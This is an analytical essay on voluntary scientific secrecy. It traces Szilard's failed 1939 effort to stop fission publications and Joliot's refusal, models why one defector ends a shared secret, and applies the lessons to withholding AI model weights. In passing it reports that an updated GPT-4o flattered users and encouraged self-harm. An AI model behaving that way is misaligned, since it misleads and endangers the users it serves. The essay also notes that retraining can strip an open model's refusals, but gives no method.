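# Voluntary scientific secrecy and the single defector, from fission to AI model weights

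## What collective withholding is and how it can end

Scientists have several times tried to keep a dangerous result out of print by voluntary agreement. The question is whether such an agreement can hold when several people each have the result. Physicists faced it in 1939 over uranium fission, and virologists and journal editors in 2011 over a bird flu virus. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face it over their most capable models.

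The idea is older than any of these cases. Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, traces it to 1935, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to the head of physics at Oxford about the danger he saw in nuclear research. Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results from the dangerous research with each other and keep them secret from everyone else. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought secrecy was alien to science, and they thought his scheme for releasing nuclear energy was unworkable, which it was in the form he then had in mind.

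Szilard wanted collective withholding, in which several independent holders of a result or artefact, under no legal compulsion, each refrain from publishing it, either by agreement or because each expects the others to refrain. A holder is a person, group or company that has the result or artefact and could publish it. The holders must be independent because a laboratory director who can order the staff to stay silent has no collective problem to solve.

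State classification differs from voluntary withholding because a government can forbid publication and punish anyone who disobeys. Szilard also sought state secrecy, patenting his ideas and persuading the British government to declare the patent secret. The same distinction applies to AI. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing their models, by law or by other means, and that companies could also decide for themselves that some models are unsafe to release. Only the companies' own decision would be voluntary. Official pressure short of a law is harder to classify, as in the bird flu dispute, which began with advice from a US government board.

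Unlike a moratorium, which stops research, withholding lets it continue and keeps only the results from the public, so secret results accumulate for as long as the pact lasts. The physicists had reason to accept this drawback in 1939 because they needed experiments to find out whether there was any danger.

Collective withholding is hard to distinguish from the ordinary delay by which scientists protect their priority. Weart notes that for centuries scientists have held results back until they were ready to publish, partly so that a rival could not take a hint and get to the next result first. The two kinds of silence look identical from outside until news of a rival arrives, when a scientist guarding priority hurries into print but a member of a pact must stay silent. Companies also withhold work for commercial reasons. Webster thinks this is the most likely explanation for why Alibaba,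 the Chinese technology group, offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service in 2026. A company's decision to keep a model to itself is therefore weak evidence of caution.

### Five ways a secret ends

A secret that several holders are keeping can end in five ways:

1. Refusal: a holder declines to join the agreement and publishes.
2. Breach: a holder that agreed to withhold publishes anyway.
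3. Leak: the thing gets out through carelessness, an insider or theft.
4. Rediscovery: someone outside the group arrives at the same result by their own work and publishes it.
5. Lifting: the holders decide to publish.

Strictly, a "defector" is a holder that agreed to withhold and then published, but the word is also used loosely for any holder that publishes while others hold back. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris fission group in 1939, was a defector only in the loose sense. He refused to enter the voluntary agreement, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project. The distinction matters because the two cases call for different responses from the other holders. They can guard against a broken agreement by choosing members carefully and penalizing any who break it. Those measures don't work on a holder who never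 agreed, who has to be persuaded with better terms or an earlier request from someone they trust.

A leak can end collective withholding even if every member remains committed to it. Sharing results privately among members also creates more copies that could leak. Joliot's group doubted that papers could circulate among laboratories in four countries without reaching Germany. The AI equivalent is theft of a model from its developer's computers. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because thieves have strong reasons to conceal a theft and victims may also prefer not to disclose it.

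Someone who rediscovers a secret has made no promise to keep it, so the secret lasts only if that person also chooses to stay silent. The likelihood of rediscovery depends on how many people could do the work. In 1939 the crucial fission experiment required ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Only two groups, one in New York and one in Paris, were attempting it, and both succeeded at about the same time.

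Partial disclosure makes it easier for outsiders to work out what is still secret. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn about nuclear fission and publish what they learned. Physics Today (2012) recounts that they started from an official report and used their own knowledge to extrapolate into secret areas. By early 1946 they had compiled a technical volume for publication. They did this under state secrecy, which was backed by penalties, and a voluntary pact has even less to deter such people.

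Lifting is the one ending that the holders choose together. They may lift because the danger has passed or a defence is ready. Sometimes they fix the date or event in advance, which makes the agreement an embargo. The American physicists who began withholding fission papers in 1940 expected to print at least some of them eventually, and Smyth hoped that this would give the authors their professional credit after the war. But holders may also lift because they think the secret is lost anyway. A person or group that refuses to withhold can publish the main fact, which leaves everyone else with little reason to hold back their own papers. The decision to lift may then be a result of that refusal, even if it looks like a free choice.

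Most of the historical evidence comes from two cases. In the spring of 1939, Szilard and his friends asked the fission laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions, but the attempt collapsed within weeks. American physicists and journal editors set up a second arrangement in 1940, and it held.

In late 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus without the details needed to repeat the work. By the end of June 2012 both papers had appeared in full.

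The fission appeal may have ended because someone refused to comply, and the H5N1 redaction because of a decision to lift it. Defection could therefore explain what happened among the physicists but not the virologists, so the two cases need separate examination.

### Fission, chain reactions and moderators

The nucleus of an atom consists of electrically charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Because a neutron has no charge, it can approach a nucleus without being pushed away. In nuclear fission, a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two nearly equal parts, releasing energy and several neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, which release neutrons that split still more, the process is called a chain reaction. If every fission caused two more, a single fission would lead to about a thousand in the tenth generation and about a million in the twentieth.

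Whether a chain reaction continues depends on what happens to the neutrons. Smyth's chapter *Statement of the Problem* gives four possibilities: a neutron escapes from the material, uranium captures it without splitting, an impurity captures it, or it causes another fission. If *n* is the average number of neutrons that a fission releases and *p* is the share of them that cause another fission, the chain sustains itself when *n* × *p* is at least 1. *n* is actually about 2.5, so at least 40 per cent of the neutrons must cause a fission. If *n* were 2, half of them would have to, and if it were below 1, no arrangement of uranium could work. The value of *n* was worth keeping secret in 1939 because it helped determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

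Engineers can raise *p* in several ways. A larger mass of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, and the critical size is the size at which neutron production just balances loss. Purer materials also help, and many impurities are tolerable only up to a few parts per million.

The other main device is a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons down through collisions. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that differ in mass. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 most readily, but fission releases fast neutrons, and uranium-238 tends to capture neutrons at intermediate speeds without splitting. A moderator mixed in with the uranium slows the neutrons below those speeds before they hit uranium again.

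A good moderator must absorb hardly any neutrons, which in practice left hydrogen, deuterium (heavy hydrogen), beryllium and carbon. Carbon was attractive because American industry produced many hundreds of tons of graphite, a form of carbon, every year, but had produced only a few pounds of concentrated deuterium in total up to 1940. The rate at which carbon absorbs neutrons was therefore a second number with military value.

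A reactor sustains a controlled chain reaction, generally using slow neutrons and a moderator. A bomb needs fast neutrons in uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-238 that captures neutrons inside a reactor turns by steps into plutonium, and chemists may find it easier to extract plutonium, a different element, than to separate two forms of uranium. A paper about reactors could therefore help someone who wanted a bomb. Weart points out that no single discovery showed how to build a bomb. It took a combination of discoveries, and several were already in print by the spring of 1939.

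### Model weights and why a release is final

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, without receiving the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are, since most developers withhold the training data and training code.

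Some closed models are much more restricted than others. Bengio and colleagues describe a range from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). A developer can also limit who may use a service. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, at first gave only organisations it considered trustworthy access to its Mythos model. The model had found longstanding flaws in widely used software.

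A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public, as Brian Tse, Oskar Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which was partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Stephen Casper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. OpenAI cannot do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

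Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone determined can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A user who runs the model can also switch off the filters around it, and further training can undo the refusals built into the weights.

Anyone may download the largest open models, but running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Webster estimates that the hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. These requirements limit who can use the models, but downloaded copies remain in circulation.

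A printed paper is as hard to recall as released weights. But the reader of a fission paper in 1939 had years of physics and engineering ahead, while someone who downloads weights has a working model. Rediscovery also works differently, because a rival needs only a model that can do the same things, not the same weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones; Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. If those estimates are right, a developer that is alone in withholding its weights delays the open release of comparable abilities by months, perhaps a year.

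## How an appeal to rival laboratories failed in 1939

When Szilard first proposed a pact in 1935, physicists had nothing to keep secret. He believed that a chain reaction would follow if some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, but nobody knew of such an element. In his letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Weart adds that British physicists suspected Szilard of wanting money because he was patenting his ideas. By the end of 1938 Szilard had lost faith in the chain reaction, and on 21 December he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent because he could not make the process work.

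That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium splits. Szilard, by then unemployed in America, heard the news in January from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton, and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. In notes headed *America 1938 through November 1940*, he later wrote that if fission released neutrons, he had wanted the laboratories in America, England and France that might think of looking for them to keep the fact secret, so that Germany would not build a bomb first.

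Szilard planned to start with Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, because he thought they were the most likely to have the same idea. But he caught a cold in the rain at Princeton, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, and spent a week or more in bed. Meanwhile, Fermi thought of a chain reaction on his own and talked about it at a private conference in Washington. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that Fermi, Joliot and the American theorist Robert Oppenheimer arrived at the idea independently within about a week.

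Szilard was almost alone in thinking of secrecy, but John Dunning, another Columbia physicist, wrote in his laboratory notebook on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep its confirmation of fission quiet because of what it might mean internationally. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), who quote the notebook in *Nuclear Fission*, think he had no chance of keeping it secret. Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had gone to Washington to announce the discovery, and a newspaper there put it on the front page on 28 January. After that, physicists could still keep secret the results of experiments on whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits and, if so, how many.

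Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, also at Columbia, to tell Fermi that such results ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself wanted to assume the worst and prepare for it.

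### The letter of 2 February

A telegram that a secretary opened by mistake drew Szilard's attention to Paris. In it, Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot, told a colleague at Columbia that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard concluded that the Paris group was working on fission and assumed it was guarding its priority, as scientists ordinarily do. Weart thinks Szilard misread the telegram, since Joliot did not begin fission experiments until late January, but the guess happened to be right.

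Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. Several copies of the letter survive in their correspondence. He asked for little, and explained that he was writing only because there was a remote possibility that he would send a cable in some weeks, which the letter would help Joliot understand. If fission released more than one neutron, he wrote, a chain reaction might be possible, and this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs. Physicists in New York had discussed whether to keep such work out of the journals and whether to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but had not decided. Szilard would cable if they took any definite steps. He also welcomed any results Joliot cared to send, and promised that if Joliot came to favour secrecy, the Americans would seriously consider his opinion.

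Szilard later recalled telling Joliot in his February letter that physicists in the three countries should discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if neutrons appeared. The letter contains no such proposal. In it, Szilard said only that a plea for censorship might follow. Badash and colleagues nevertheless write that Joliot's team disregarded such a plea when it submitted its first paper on neutrons.

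Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later. He asked for help for another Italian refugee and mentioned that he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but he wrote nothing about secrecy. The French therefore had a tentative letter from Szilard, who held no post at Columbia, and had learned from Fermi, the university's leading nuclear physicist, that they had competition. Weart thinks they had every reason to believe that Fermi would publish first if they held back.

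No cable came, because the Americans had not agreed on anything. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris group, recalled that after some weeks his group assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, so it published.

### The neutrons in New York and Paris

The experiment was awkward because an experimenter has to fire neutrons at uranium to split it, then find a few new neutrons among the many old ones. Szilard solved this by using slow neutrons to cause fission and looking for fast ones coming out. Gamma rays from radium in the middle of a block of beryllium split beryllium nuclei and release slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons that appear once uranium is in place must come from the uranium.

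Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, Benjamin Liebowitz, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium shipped from England. Columbia let him work there as a guest for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn, who had built a suitable detector, needed only an afternoon to see the neutrons. Fermi and Herbert Anderson's experiment, which had a different design, worked poorly at first because their source gave off fast neutrons. They borrowed Szilard's source and got the same result.

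The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day. A few days later Szilard met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, in Washington. Szilard and Teller argued for secrecy, and Fermi argued that publication was basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion Fermi said he would abide by the majority's wish, and he arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely. This was the first actual agreement to withhold results, and it depended on Fermi's consent even though he thought secrecy was wrong.

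It came too late to affect Paris. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski had already reported in *Nature*, the British weekly, that fission releases neutrons.

The accounts of that week differ slightly. Weart puts the request for delay after the Washington meeting, while Szilard remembered asking for a short delay when he submitted the papers and an indefinite one after the meeting. Weart also dates the Paris note to 16 March, while Ord and the citation printed with Szilard's recollections give 18 March. The later date is more likely because it falls exactly five weeks before 22 April, when the same weekly published the group's next paper. It also fits a cable in which the Americans told Paris that they had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared. Whichever date is right, the French had submitted their note before the participants in the Washington meeting agreed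 to hold anything back.

Fermi now saw no sense in refusing to publish. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was the figure that mattered. He also thought that if the Americans kept silent, Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. But Joliot's group had found the neutrons at about the same time as Columbia and without its help. The threat of missing Columbia's papers was weak because the group could expect to keep making progress alone.

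Unable to agree, the two men put the question to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

### The terms of the scheme and who accepted them

Szilard did not wait for Pegram's decision. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who had also emigrated, was a close friend of Halban. On 31 March he signed a telegram to Halban that he and Szilard had drafted together. It contained the firm request that Szilard had held back in February, with these terms:

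1. Authors would go on sending papers to journals as usual.
2. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow.
3. Authors would send their results in manuscript to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

Weart identifies the use of journals as an addition to the 1935 plan. A journal that had received a paper could certify who made the discovery and when, so an author who kept silent would not lose the credit. In their telegram, Weisskopf and Szilard set no date for printing the papers, did not say who would judge that the danger was over, and proposed no penalty for a laboratory that agreed and then published.

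Weisskopf cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett the same day and asked him to win over *Nature* and the *Proceedings* of the Royal Society, citing a remote but not negligible chance of grave misuse in Europe. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge, asking him to support Blackett. He said that American scientists were willing to cooperate but knew their interests might suffer if scientists elsewhere published and they did not. American consent therefore depended to some extent on what other countries did.

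Szilard's friends had meanwhile approached the other laboratories. From Weart's account and Szilard's recollections, the positions in early April were roughly these:

| Person or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Szilard and Zinn, Fermi and Anderson (Columbia) | Had papers waiting at the *Physical Review*; Fermi wanted to print them |
| Richard Roberts and Merle Tuve (Carnegie Institution, Washington) | Promised to help withhold future papers |
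| Maurice Goldhaber (University of Illinois) | Knew the Columbia results and had promised secrecy |
| John Tate (editor, *Physical Review*) | Knew of the plan and could put authors in touch with the group |
| Niels Bohr (Copenhagen, then visiting America) | Agreed to go along, but doubted that it would work |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft (Britain) | Promised support; the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to follow |
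| Ernest Lawrence (Berkeley) | Probably heard of the plan in New York on 3 April |
| Joliot, Halban and Kowarski (Paris) | Had not yet answered |

Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything on fission, though he apparently did not send it at once. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and he thought important results would be hard to hide from military experts.

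Weart judges that the campaign came "within an inch of success". That fairly describes how many people had agreed, since an unemployed refugee and his friends had won support in three of the four countries within a few days. It is less convincing as a forecast that the secret would have lasted. Most participants had promised to withhold future results but had not yet had to withhold any. Berkeley's position was uncertain, and Lawrence had written to colleagues in early February that Luis Alvarez, one of his physicists, was looking for neutrons from fission. Agreement from Paris would have solved the most urgent problem, but these others would have remained.

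### Why the Paris group refused

The French answered around 5 April. They had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised, and they called the proposal of 31 March very reasonable but too late. The previous week they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work.

The French had misunderstood what Roberts found. His group had seen delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments of a split nucleus give off seconds later. These neutrons are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot's group had found the neutrons that fission itself releases. The news agency confused the two in a second release, dated 16 March, which described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Weart thinks the French very likely saw this release. They would have learned from it that the secret was getting out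 in America and that someone else was getting credit for their discovery.

Szilard cabled back that Roberts's neutrons were harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers too, or whether they thought everyone should publish everything. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. Weart dates this last exchange to 7 April, though the file copy of Szilard's cable is dated 5 April. Joliot refused even after Szilard had corrected him about Roberts, so the mistaken release cannot have been his only reason.

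Weart reconstructs the other reasons from what members of the group later recalled. They were as alarmed by Hitler as the Americans were, but they expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons. The only bomb anyone had seriously considered would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had discovered plutonium or worked out how to separate a useful quantity of uranium-235. Given what they knew, they were right to think a bomb unlikely for many years, so secrecy would have meant an immediate sacrifice for a distant benefit.

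Joliot also objected on principle, since he believed strongly in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. But Fermi believed much the same and had still given way to a majority, so this principle alone did not determine whether a scientist would agree to secrecy.

The group needed money to develop industrial nuclear energy and feared it would have trouble raising any if rivals published first. Under the scheme, a journal's record of when it received a paper might protect Joliot's credit for a discovery, but he could hardly use an unpublished result to impress a funder in 1939.

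The French also doubted that everyone would comply with a pact that had no precedent, and its apparent sponsors made it less credible. As far as they knew, two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. Fermi had in fact agreed to hold his paper, and Bohr was cooperating, but Szilard and Weisskopf did not tell the French. The telegram of 31 March referred only to "various physicists" whose papers were waiting.

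The French expected the shared manuscripts to leak even if everyone complied. They also assumed that German and Soviet scientists already understood the importance of chain reactions. Fermi and Bohr, too, doubted that secrecy could work.

Joliot gave a shorter explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that he had found the request embarrassing, since he was certainly among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. He said his only reasons for declining were that other laboratories were working on the question and that scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what fission could mean for energy. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the research.

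Joliot's letter leaves out the money and the objection to secrecy on principle. It was written in the same month as the refusal, whereas part of the later evidence comes from Kowarski's 1967 testimony to an American patent compensation board. But Joliot was writing to a man he had just turned down and may have chosen to give his more courteous reasons. Both accounts include the points that other laboratories could do the work and that much of it was already public, so these reasons are the best supported.

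Joliot's condition was also very hard to meet. Taken literally, it required an agreement among all capable laboratories, including the German ones, and Szilard's purpose was to keep the results from Germany.

### How Columbia gave way

After Joliot refused, Szilard cabled him that Columbia had decided to publish the papers it had sent to the *Physical Review*, and presented the decision as a consequence of Joliot's cable. Weart likewise says that Pegram thought secrecy had become hopeless, but adds that Pegram did not know how much progress Szilard had made everywhere but France.

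In his recollections, Szilard gives another explanation, which he says he heard from Pegram. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments. Rabi concluded that the results had already spread and that there was no point in keeping them secret. But Goldhaber was part of the pact and knew because Szilard had written to him, and he was keeping the secret as he had promised.

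Both explanations may be true. Joliot's refusal gave Pegram a strong reason to publish, and the story about Goldhaber would have made the remaining secret look less valuable than it was. Szilard was also poorly placed to resist. Rabi had warned him that he was alone in the Columbia group in wanting secrecy and that his position there would become impossible. On 6 April, during the exchange with Paris, Pegram wrote to confirm that Szilard was a guest of the department until 1 June.

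The Americans had tried to organise the silence, but the Columbia papers appeared in the *Physical Review* of 15 April. The French, who had refused to join, sent *Nature* their own estimate of the number of neutrons on 7 April, and it came out on 22 April, a week after the Columbia papers.

Joliot was not a defector in any sense when he submitted the March note, because nobody had asked him to withhold it and the Americans had not yet agreed to withhold anything. He became one in the loose sense in April, when he sent off a more important result even though he knew others were holding papers back and had received a clear request to do the same. He broke no promise, and he told the others openly what he intended to do. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, an official American biography, says the effort at self-censorship largely collapsed when he refused to cooperate. This is right about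 April, but it leaves out the February letter and the cable that never followed, which makes the French look less reasonable than they were.

### Why the April paper mattered more

In March the French had shown only that fission releases some neutrons. In April they estimated the number at between three and four. Badash and colleagues give the figure as 3.5, well above the true value.

The error made a chain reaction look easier than it is, because it lowered the share of neutrons that must cause another fission:

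| Estimate of neutrons per fission | Share that must cause another fission |
|---|---|
| 2 (Columbia) | 50 per cent |
| 2.5 (true value) | 40 per cent |
| 3.5 (Paris) | about 29 per cent |

If the French figure was right, an arrangement of uranium could lose more than two-thirds of its neutrons and still sustain a chain reaction. Weart says the paper convinced many physicists that such a reaction was a real possibility, and several of them contacted their governments within days.

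In response to the paper, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on using uranium as a source of energy, and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The ministry put Abraham Esau, head of the national standards bureau, in charge of a conference, which met on 29 April, a week after the paper appeared. The participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. According to Badash and colleagues, Esau also stopped the export of uranium compounds and opened talks to obtain radium from the Joachimsthal mines in newly occupied Czechoslovakia.

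Two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. The army gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, its expert on nuclear physics, who had set up a research office by the summer. When war began in September, Germany was the only great power with a military office devoted entirely to the uses of fission.

In Britain, the physicist George Thomson thought the French result was vitally important and decided to warn the government. An explosive seemed much less likely than a source of power, but serious enough to investigate. By 26 April, the minister responsible for coordinating defence had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The Belgian mining company had little in stock, but its president agreed to report any unusual interest in the metal. Thomson and Mark Oliphant,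 a physicist at Birmingham, began experiments.

The Soviet evidence is weaker. Weart says only that news of the French work may have played a part, and perhaps prompted the letters about uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time. Badash and colleagues are more confident that Soviet scientists were reacting to Joliot's team. They repeat a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told students the discovery meant a bomb could be built that would destroy a city.

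### Would the programmes have started anyway?

Katja Grace examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to *New report*, MIRI's summary of her findings, Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

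The timing strongly supports part of this claim. Scientists in Germany and Britain approached their governments within days of the paper, and historians connect both approaches to it. But the government efforts might have started later without the paper. Calling all the early efforts weapons programmes is also a stretch, since the education ministry in Berlin was responding to a proposal about energy.

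Much of the relevant information would have been public without Joliot. American newspapers had been writing about atomic power since January, and a Science Service release of 24 February quoted Fermi on the possibility of a chain reaction. At the end of April, reporters covered an American Physical Society meeting where Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy the area for miles around a laboratory. German physicists could read all this. They could also have tried to count the neutrons themselves, though this was difficult and few laboratories had the equipment.

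In June Siegfried Flügge, who worked at a chemistry institute in Berlin, published an article on practical uses of nuclear energy. He calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second and explode violently. The article shows that a German scientist could publish this conclusion within a few months. It is weaker evidence that he would have done so if the pact had held, because he was reviewing published fission research from around the world, which by then included the neutron measurements.

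Historians who think secrecy was hopeless do not always mean the same secret. Badash and colleagues say there was no chance of suppressing the news in January, when Dunning's group wanted to keep the energy of fission quiet. Ord thinks secrecy became impossible after the two papers in *Nature*, by which time the number of neutrons released per fission was also public. It is quite possible that the general idea could not be protected in January but the neutron number could have stayed secret for some months more.

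The outbreak of war would probably have drawn governments in by the autumn anyway. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, makes a similar argument to Grace about the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which many accounts treat as the origin of the American bomb. Wellerstein suspects that if the letter had not led to a government committee on uranium, another part of the government would have created something similar. He does not apply this reasoning to Joliot's paper, but it fits, because several people in each country understood fission well enough to raise the alarm, and the French estimate was only one of the things that might have prompted them.

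An earlier start also made less difference than one might expect. The British effort had almost lapsed by the autumn, when senior scientific advisers doubted that anyone could make a bomb. It recovered in the spring of 1940, after Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. The Paris paper had not addressed that question. The Soviet Union gave uranium research a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. MIRI reports Grace's view that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways events might have gone. But she thinks this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons.

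Publication also helped the side that Szilard wanted to win. The French paper prompted Thomson, among others, to act, and Wellerstein traces the real turning point in the American programme to a British report of 1941. If the pact had held, however, cooperating laboratories in England would still have received manuscripts, while German physicists would have had to wait or do the work themselves. The most plausible damage claim is therefore that Joliot's paper deprived the Allies of a possible head start of some months. That is much less than causing the programmes to exist, but it is a serious loss if one judges by what people knew in April 1939, when nobody could tell how the German project would turn out.

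Wellerstein sees some benefit in the failed campaign, because it led physicists to think seriously about weapons and about reviewing papers for security. But America had little such review before 1940, and until then individual scientists again had to decide for themselves whether to publish. In June 1939, Peierls hesitated before publishing a paper on the critical mass of uranium. He went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate enough uranium-235.

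Szilard did not think that publication had revealed the most dangerous information. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot, thanking him for his April letter and regretting that they had not been able to arrange a policy that everyone accepted. He wrote that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication later, as "a sort of second line of defense". Early that month he also calculated that graphite was a very promising moderator for a uranium reactor, but he did not mention graphite in the letter.

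## Why one defector is enough

By early April 1939 Szilard and his friends had persuaded most of the laboratories they approached, but a single refusal still ended the attempt. A shared secret lasts only while everyone who knows it stays silent, so a large group can fail to keep one even if each member is very reliable. From here on, "defector" has its loose sense.

Suppose a secret has *n* holders, each with the same independent probability *p* of publishing it during some period. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the secret gets out with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the secret gets out 40 per cent of the time with ten holders and 64 per cent of the time with twenty. For ten holders to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret, *p* must be about 1 per cent. The risk also grows over time. If *p* is 5 per cent per year, ten holders have only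 a 21 per cent chance of keeping the secret for three years.

Real holders do not decide independently, because they read the same news and consult the same colleagues. In the extreme case, all ten follow one adviser who recommends publication 5 per cent of the time. The secret then fails 5 per cent of the time, and adding holders would not change that. In a milder case, each holder has a 1 per cent chance of publishing in four periods out of five, but a rumour or a crisis raises it to 21 per cent in the fifth. The average is still 5 per cent, but the secret fails about 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 40 per cent expected if the holders decided independently. The rate is lower because defections cluster in the bad periods, and those after the first make no difference to whether the secret is kept.

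In that example the group fails about 10 per cent of the time in quiet periods and 91 per cent in bad ones. A pact that has held through several quiet years therefore gives little evidence of how it would fare in a crisis. A shared influence can also raise everyone's chance of publishing. If a rumour spreads that the secret is already out, as Rabi believed at Columbia, every holder has a reason to stop keeping it.

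### The unilateralist's curse

Choosing holders who care only about the public good is not enough to keep *p* low. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it more often than it should, because the most optimistic actor decides for the group.

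In their model, publication has the same true value *V* for everyone, no matter who publishes. Each holder has only an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is negative, a single holder wrongly publishes with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *n* does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ. This is the earlier failure formula, except that *p* is now the probability of an honest mistake.

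Suppose publication is worth −1 and the holders' errors in estimating that value are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single holder publishes only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one holder publishes rises to about 50 per cent with four holders and 58 per cent with five. The holders are unbiased, and the average of five estimates would usually be negative. But the largest of the five errors is about 1.16 on average, which is just enough to make a harmful publication look worthwhile to one holder.

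Underestimating the value of publication does little harm in this model. If publication is worth +1, some of the five will underrate it, but at least one almost certainly will not, and that person can publish alone.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders estimate an item's value independently and the highest bid wins, the winner has probably overestimated it.

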